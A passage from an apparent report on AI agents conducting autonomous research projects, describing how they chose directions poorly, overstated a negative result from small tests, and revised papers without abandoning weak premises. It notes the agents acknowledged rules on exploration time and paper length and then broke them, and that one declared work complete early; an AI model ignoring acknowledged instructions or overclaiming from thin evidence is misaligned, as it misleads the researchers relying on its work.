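The agents were much worse at choosing a research direction. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. In the other project, the agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small or artificial tests. It then argued that no method of the kind it had been looking for could work. One of the original researchers called this conclusion a "huge leap" from a few unsuccessful attempts.

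After that, neither agent abandoned its approach to start again. Over 15 rounds of revision, their own AI reviewer never recommended accepting either paper, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues describe this as backtracking locally but not at the level of the project. The failure resembles a false belief more than a loop, because each revision was new but kept the same weak premise. Repairing individual errors better would not have helped much, since the agents were already repairing nearly all of them.

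The scaffold doesn't fully explain this behaviour. It let the agents start subagents that had no record of the failed attempts, but the agents rarely used them to start over. Because of the bug, the scaffold also restarted the main agent's session 14 times in one project and five times in the other. The failures were similar in both projects, which suggests that lost context was not the main cause. Compaction may have done more harm to the agents' instructions. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time and paper length, then broke them later in the run.

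The experiment may have encouraged the agents to keep going with a weak result, because it required a finished paper and gave them no way to report failure. It also covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the underlying problem was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or an inability to abandon an early conclusion.

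GPT-5.6 Sol, running on Codex, had some of the same trouble when it repeated the data project. Like Opus, it produced a negative result from experiments that were too small. It used most of its $3,000 to try out different ideas and ran out of money in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. Opus had left more than half of its budget unspent in both projects, and in one it declared the work complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection from its own reviewer. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that several more weeks would have led Opus to a positive result, even if the evidence could have supported one.
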